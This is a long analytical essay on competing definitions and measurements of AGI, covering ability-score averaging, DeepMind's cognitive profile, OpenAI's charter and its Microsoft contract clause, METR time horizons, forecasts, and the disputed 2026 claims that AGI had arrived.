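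Results from 2026 still look uneven. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in an article on AGI for the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics benchmark and 72.6% on one for operating a computer, but 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. Wu concludes that the model does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer. That may be right, but scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The office benchmark might be harder for people too. Finding where a model is weak compared with people requires giving both the same tasks.

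### What an average hides

GPT-5 averaged 57% despite a zero for storing memories. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, because reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting memories. A system that entirely lacks one of these abilities should therefore not be scored as more than halfway to general intelligence.

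Fourati replaces the average with a family of means, controlled by a number p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The ten values of s are the scores. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula would require dividing by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

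GPT-5 scores 0 for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0 however high its other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.00726, so the product of all ten becomes 0.00000000726, and its tenth root is about 0.15. The last column of the next table shows the effect of raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0 to 30 and changing nothing else.

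| | Storage = 0 | Storage = 0, with Fourati's floor | Storage = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | about 15 | about 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | almost 0 | about 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | almost 0 | 30 |

The same improvement adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and about 39 to the geometric mean with the floor. A developer could raise the arithmetic mean by improving any ability, but would have to fix the memory to raise the geometric mean.

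Fourati summarizes the results by averaging them over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. The paper used a slightly earlier set of GPT-5 scores that came to 58 instead of 57.

The objection to the plain average is a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They note that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total. The replacement figure of 24 is harder to defend because it depends on the floor. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but tests this coarse could hardly distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth. Raising the floor to 0.01 would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 15 to about 39 without any change in its test results.

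Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on the same puzzles, and no one has concluded that it has 95.8% of general intelligence.

The method gives odd results when Fourati applies it inside each ability. GPT-5's auditory score falls from about 60 to nearly 0 because it failed on rhythm, music and the sounds within words, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. By that rule, a person with good hearing who could not keep a beat or judge a tune would have almost no auditory ability. Severe amnesia raises a similar doubt about the whole method, because someone who can't form new memories may still reason, talk and solve problems well. Most people would say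 that such a person has general intelligence and a serious disability. Choosing a value of p can't settle whether the intelligence or the disability matters more when deciding if a machine is AGI.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed reporting a profile and leaving out the total. Their ten faculties overlap only partly with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic:

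- perception, taking in information from the surroundings
- generation, producing text, speech or actions
- attention, focusing on what matters
- learning, acquiring knowledge and skills
- memory, keeping and recalling information
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

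The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. Neither mathematics nor speed is a faculty of its own. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

Evaluators test the system, give the same tasks to adults with at least an upper secondary education (an American high-school degree), and then work out the system's percentile on each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people and others at the limit of human ability. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly on written answers. Evaluators also estimate the uncertainty in each result, because a system can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

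A profile of a system's scores in each faculty can show differences between two systems with the same average, but it doesn't determine whether either one is AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe a system below the human median in at least one of ten faculties, one above the median in all ten, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten, but they don't choose any of these as the threshold for AGI.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems, since many of the tests did not exist yet. They offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In 2023, Morris and colleagues had singled out learning and metacognition as essential to generality. Burnell and colleagues' framework makes the most careful comparison with people, but Hendrycks and colleagues' cruder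 scale is the one that produced results for real models.

### Which humans to compare with

"Human-level" means something different in each proposal. Suppose a system programs better than 60% of professional programmers. Under DeepMind's 2023 levels, it is Competent at programming, well short of Expert. The 2026 sample is representative of adults, few of whom can program at all, so the same system would outperform nearly everyone in it at programming. Comparison with professionals is more useful to someone hiring a programmer, and comparison with adults in general to someone asking whether a machine has the abilities of an ordinary person.

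The well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard is more of an ideal than a group of people. They say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, nobody knows how many well-educated adults would score 100%.

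A requirement to be above average at everything would also exclude most people. By definition, half of a sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the actual share is larger. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would qualify. Being above the median in all ten may be a sensible standard for a machine meant to do anything a person can, since different people can do different things, but it is higher than "human-level" suggests.

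### Whether tests made for people work on machines

A human intelligence test takes an hour or two and covers very little of what a person can do. It is informative because people's scores correlate with many abilities it doesn't test. A child who can repeat a long string of digits backward, for example, will probably also do fairly well at school, though repeating digits is unimportant in itself. Whether the same test is informative about a machine depends on whether the machine's abilities correlate in the same way.

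Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. He looked for this correlation in 19 language models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single underlying score could explain 90% of the variation between the models, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human test batteries. By this standard, language models have more general intelligence than people do.

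The correlation is compatible with the uneven profile. It shows that a model that beats other models at mathematics usually beats them at coding too, but not that the model is as good at one as at the other by human standards. Every model in the group could also share a weakness that the correlation doesn't reveal. None of the five benchmarks tested whether a model could remember something from the day before.

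Krakauer is also cautious about what causes the correlation between models' scores. Human test-takers are separate people from one population, while each new model is its developer's attempt to improve on earlier ones. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which produces a strong correlation even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to raise scores on known benchmarks. When Krakauer compared models only with others of the same period, a single score explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. The 64% figure comes from four models, so it is only weak evidence that the abilities are becoming less correlated.

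An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer discusses, found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models. They preferred to call this factor achievement, meaning knowledge and skill already acquired, because they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. The models they studied predate the recent ARC-AGI results.

For these reasons, a high score on a human test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before including them in an AGI benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, or asking different ones of the same kind, to find out whether a model has learned the skill or just the test. A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one. For example, a system that can't recall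 yesterday's conversation by any means lacks that ability, whatever the cause.

### Equal weights and tools

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10 points to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the abilities are divided. The list of 16 human abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which makes long-term memory worth 20 points. The split is sensible for machines, since GPT-5 could retrieve facts from its training but could not store new ones. If the two were combined into one ability on which GPT-5 scored 20%, the average of its 0% and 40%, its total would be 61%. If speed were also left out, as in DeepMind's framework, the total would be 65%.

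Other researchers have used the same psychological theory but weighted abilities very differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, because the body is important in human thinking. The other half is the average of scores for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A language model that was perfect at all four kinds of reasoning but could not sense or move would get 50%. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose no points for being unable to move.

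The theory describes how abilities vary together in people, but it doesn't determine how much each should count toward calling a machine AGI. One could weight abilities by how much they matter for practical tasks, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have much to learn about how much each matters. Until researchers know more, the separate scores are more informative than any total.

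Tools raise another problem because they can change the separate scores. If a system answers a history question by searching the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat search as a workaround that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to evaluate the whole system, would give the human participants the same tools. For some purposes, people with tools are the right comparison. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should be compared with a person driving a car with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

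This choice matters most for long-term memory. If a harness lets a model write notes after each conversation and read them before the next, the system can remind its user of last week's grocery list even though the model's weights have not changed. People who keep a diary also rely on an external record, but they remember a good deal without it. If a grader gave the notes 30% for memory storage, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, and its geometric mean from about 15 to about 54. That would raise the geometric mean more than perfect scores in vision, hearing and speed combined.

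## Defining AGI by the work it can do

Some definitions of AGI take an employer's point of view and compare AI with people at work. An employer has little reason to care whether a system remembers last week's meeting in its weights or in a file of notes, as long as it does the job. The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition can depend on how one counts work. When Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the arrival of AGI, the two companies reportedly agreed to use a profit figure instead.

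### The wording of the charter

"Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition rules out systems that need a person to check each step. Unlike Morris and colleagues' levels, the definition combines ability with independence, but it leaves open whether a system has to work alone or only be able to. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because a set of specialized programs, such as one for accounting and another for law, might together outperform people at most work even if none of them was general.

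"Outperform" means doing better than people, and paraphrases often lower that bar. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction, counts systems that work "at or above human level". Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human", which also leaves out physical work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Even the original wording doesn't specify whether "outperform" refers to quality, speed or price, or whether "humans" are average workers or the best in their profession.

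"Economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, so on a strict reading AGI would need robots. METR avoids this in its briefing by using "AGI" only for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months.

### What "most" counts

In a hypothetical workforce of 100 people, 60 do physical work for $30,000 a year, 30 do desk work for $60,000, and 10 are desk-based specialists who earn $150,000. Their pay totals $5.1 million a year. The table shows how much of the work three systems could do better than the people who do it now.

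| The system outperforms | Share of all jobs | Share of all wages | Share of non-physical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk workers | 30% | 35% | 75% |
| Desk workers and specialists | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Physical workers | 60% | 35% | 0% |

The system in the second row can do all of the non-physical work and most of the work measured by value, but it can't do most people's jobs. A robot that could do only the physical jobs would qualify if each job counted equally, but not if jobs were weighted by value or if only non-physical work counted. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting by wages, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

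Counting the jobs a system can do also leaves out jobs it can only partly do. A system that could do 80% of the tasks in every job, but never the other 20%, would do most of the work without being able to replace any worker.

Weighting work by wages creates another problem, because automation changes prices. Suppose the second system takes over all 40 desk and specialist jobs, and competition cuts the price of that work by 90%. The value of the work falls from $3.3 million to $330,000, while the physical workers still earn $1.8 million. The system now does about 15% of the work by value, so it no longer qualifies as AGI, even though it can do everything it could before. A definition that weights work by wages therefore needs to use prices from a fixed year.

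### Related definitions

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which an AI would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The second system in the table would score 40%. Because the test gives a fraction, researchers would have to decide what "most" means only when they want to declare that a system is AGI. The test also requires machines only to do jobs acceptably, which is a lower standard than outperforming people.

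Surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", a term that has had more than one meaning. Sarma and colleagues quote a definition in which machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so a system that can't do plumbing could still qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a large survey of researchers in which machines have to accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans.

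The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on society. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested 10% annual growth in the world economy as a similar test for AGI. AI could meet either test without any single system being good at everything.

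Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He also imagined millions of copies running at once and working faster than people. Running that many copies at that speed depends on how many chips someone owns as well as on the model's ability.

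### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's definition of AGI, unlike most, had legal consequences. From the start of its partnership with Microsoft in 2019, OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. According to Fortune, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

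The charter's wording was too vague for such a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", though someone would still have to judge whether a system could earn the money before it had done so. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from a narrow product, such as a system for placing advertisements, while a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The figure makes more sense as a business arrangement, since it would have protected investors until they could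 collect what OpenAI owed them.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement without giving the definition the panel would use. A declaration would now have much less effect, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end, and Microsoft could lose access to confidential research methods before the 2030 deadline.

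The clause apparently lasted another six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the news site The Verge both take the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, which seems right. The companies replaced a condition they might have disputed in court with dates and a cap on the total.

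### Ability and economic effect

The profit test is an extreme case of a problem with any definition based on economic results. Those results depend on adoption, price and law as well as ability. A system might diagnose illness better than any doctor but earn nothing where only doctors may legally make diagnoses. METR's briefing similarly says that whether AGI would cause mass unemployment depends partly on how fast companies adopt it and what regulators allow.

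Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when an ability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects society. The delays between these stages can be long. American factories saw productivity gains across whole sectors only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but wide use does not necessarily raise productivity.

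People who care mainly about economic effects may be content to wait for them. For everyone else, the best approach is to read the charter's definition as a claim about ability and test it directly. Researchers can give a sample of real work to AI systems and to people, then compare the results. They can do this before any company adopts the system or any law changes, but the difficulty is finding a fair sample.

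### Time horizons

The most influential attempt at such a measurement is METR's "time horizon". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks that require research or software engineering skills. It measured each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. The model usually finishes much faster than the person.

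METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 0.8.

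When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, tdo (2025) noted that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, and extending the curve gives a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
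| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | extension of the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | extension of the curve |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Whether a system counts as AGI under the charter can depend on how reliable it has to be, because an autonomous worker must succeed without someone else redoing the work. Suppose a project consists of five consecutive tasks that must all succeed, and nobody catches the mistakes. A system that succeeds at each task 50% of the time will complete the project about 3% of the time. At 80% per task, it will complete the project about 33% of the time, and at 99%, about 95%. But if results are quick to check, even a 50%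 success rate can be very useful, because the user can run the system again when it fails.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure therefore won't always help. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely delegate them.

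People aren't perfectly reliable either. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A model that would replace a worker should therefore be compared with the worker's own success rate, which may be well below 99% on a hard task.

### The latest figures

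METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but it is presumably 50%, the level METR normally uses for its headline figures. In May, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could finish tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes with an 80% success rate. The newest models can probably finish much longer tasks at that rate, since METR has found very similar trends at both levels.

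The figures for long tasks are imprecise. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of one work week could really be about two days or more than two weeks. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

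Doubling the horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

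### From test tasks to real jobs

A system with a one-week horizon may still be unable to do a week of someone's job. METR's regular tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR compares the person who could do them to a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project and the people involved. A system can't reach a long horizon just by doing many short tasks, since a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

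*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included some work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

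OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% success, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from a general index of AI ability, not METR's measurements of those models, but the extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

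The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the two models in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This trial comes closer to testing the charter's definition than any automatically graded test does. But it covers one small research organization, so its result can't be applied to accountants or translators. Testing the definition properly would take similar trials in many occupations, weighted by each one's share of the economy.

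### How forecasts depend on the definition

When people expect AGI to arrive also depends on how they define it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used an unusually exact definition. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

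These conditions solve several of the problems with the charter. Requiring success in every occupation avoids the question of how to weight them, and fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps it from changing. The conditions also make the definition very demanding, because failing at a single occupation could keep systems from qualifying as AGI for years.

| What has to happen | Who gave the forecast | Median year |
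|---|---|---|
| AGI by the rules of the forecasting site Metaculus, which are easier to meet than many definitions | Metaculus users, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting), spring 2026 | 2047 |
| Machines do every task better or more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
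| Full automation of labor | The same researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The 2050 and 2047 medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave that an 80% chance. Experts therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of 80%. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than its arrival.

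The groups in the table include different people surveyed at different times, so definitions don't explain all of the differences. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same survey. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, which could account for some of the 69-year gap. But even factory electrification took no more than about four decades to raise productivity, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from wording, as Sarma and colleagues also suggest. People seem to give later dates when they think about whole occupations than about tasks.

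## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether the term is still useful

In early 2026, the typical forecaster expected AGI in 2033 or later. On September 3, OpenAI's president told reporters that AGI might already exist. Three days later, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI trains its models on, wrote that it did. Neither proposed a test for it. Most of the researchers who replied thought the evidence was missing, while a few people think AGI arrived years ago. Much of this disagreement comes from how AGI is defined, and several of the definitions would also exclude an ordinary person.

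### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI held a briefing for reporters on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but adding that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

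When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it would have under the old agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead. Siegler took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, though he also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

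Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less guarded, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply the 400,000 additional chips that Huang mentioned in the same post. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the claim false.

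Huang had made a similar claim in March. He defined AGI then as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). He didn't mention this standard in September. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could meet it in theory, but that until someone builds such a business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone, "it's a hypothetical". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's latest earnings call Huang had called AGI a senseless milestone, because AI had already reached it for certain tasks.

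The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what AI would be smarter at, and with what tools and memory. Without answers, nobody can check whether Brockman is right.

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, was fairly impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the evidence that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he said nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He was harsher about Huang, who in his view had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question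 by corporate fiat".

ARC Prize, whose games produced Astra's most striking results, called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence for that claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games measure only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. He was also confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

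Walsh would probably be right, but one such failure would not settle much. Under DeepMind's 2023 levels, for example, a general system has to perform well at most tasks, not all of them. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, made a more practical complaint to Roytburg. He had asked an AI model to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The model was GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

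The research company Forrester partly agreed with Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria the company had published a year earlier: learning, building tools and collaborating. Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC games, and it learned within each session. Forrester considers Astra's collaboration weak because it doesn't adapt to a user's preferences over months as a colleague would. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but they are lenient. Forrester's first stage of AGI covers systems effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision", which is close to what Pennachin and Goertzel meant by narrow AI.

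### Pass-or-fail tests

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, found no generally accepted test. The candidates include:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.
- The Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they designed it.
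- The coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
- The Marcus-Brundage test, in which AI has to succeed at eight of ten difficult tasks, from following the plot of a new movie to making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

The society's only evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace test came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test may also be too easy for systems whose abilities nobody designed one by one.

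Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Astra is software, so it would need a robot body to attempt the test. We would learn little about its intelligence if it failed, since a person who can't lift a kettle may still be intelligent. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a company could presumably build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else.

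The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI can't do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will pay $2,000. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and writing Pulitzer-caliber books. Attempts are limited to about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and using ten completely separate systems doesn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

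Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks. Two more require an expert, and the other four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. To pass, a system must complete eight tasks, including at least two of the hardest four, which almost no human could do. Forrester objects, with some justification, that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality, so the test, like the imitation game, can support a claim of AGI much better than it can refute one.

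On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that no AI he knew of had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (reprinted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Within days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer can check. One of the ten tasks is to make such translations, but one proof isn't enough, because a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

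The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the discovery itself, because a different system made it. That rule is sensible for judging a single model, but OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so it may be fair to count what several models can do together.

### The case that AGI came earlier

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that AGI was here by 2023. An obvious objection is that language models learn one task, predicting the next word of a text, much as a chess program learns chess. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas replies that this task is special because predicting text well requires extensive knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

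Someone who loses language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that users can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

Agüera y Arcas's argument is about breadth, so anyone who thinks AGI also has to be competent can accept it and still conclude that the models of 2023 were not AGI.

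His definition also gives Brockman and Huang no reason to date the arrival of AGI to September 2026, because although Astra meets it easily, so did much older models.

### The case that it has not come

Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet. It would be more compact than a human brain and would learn and reason better than a person, despite having read far less. That standard is higher than matching people, but needing too much data also counts against a system under less demanding definitions. Under Chollet's, for example, Astra's prior training counts against it because it included vastly more text than anyone could read. But Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than the people who completed them, so it seems to learn efficiently in new situations of that kind.

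Another limitation is that what Astra learns during a session "dies with the run", as Forrester observes. A person who works out a game on Monday will usually play it better on Tuesday, but Astra has to rely on whatever notes its harness kept. This is probably the clearest difference between Astra and an ordinary adult.

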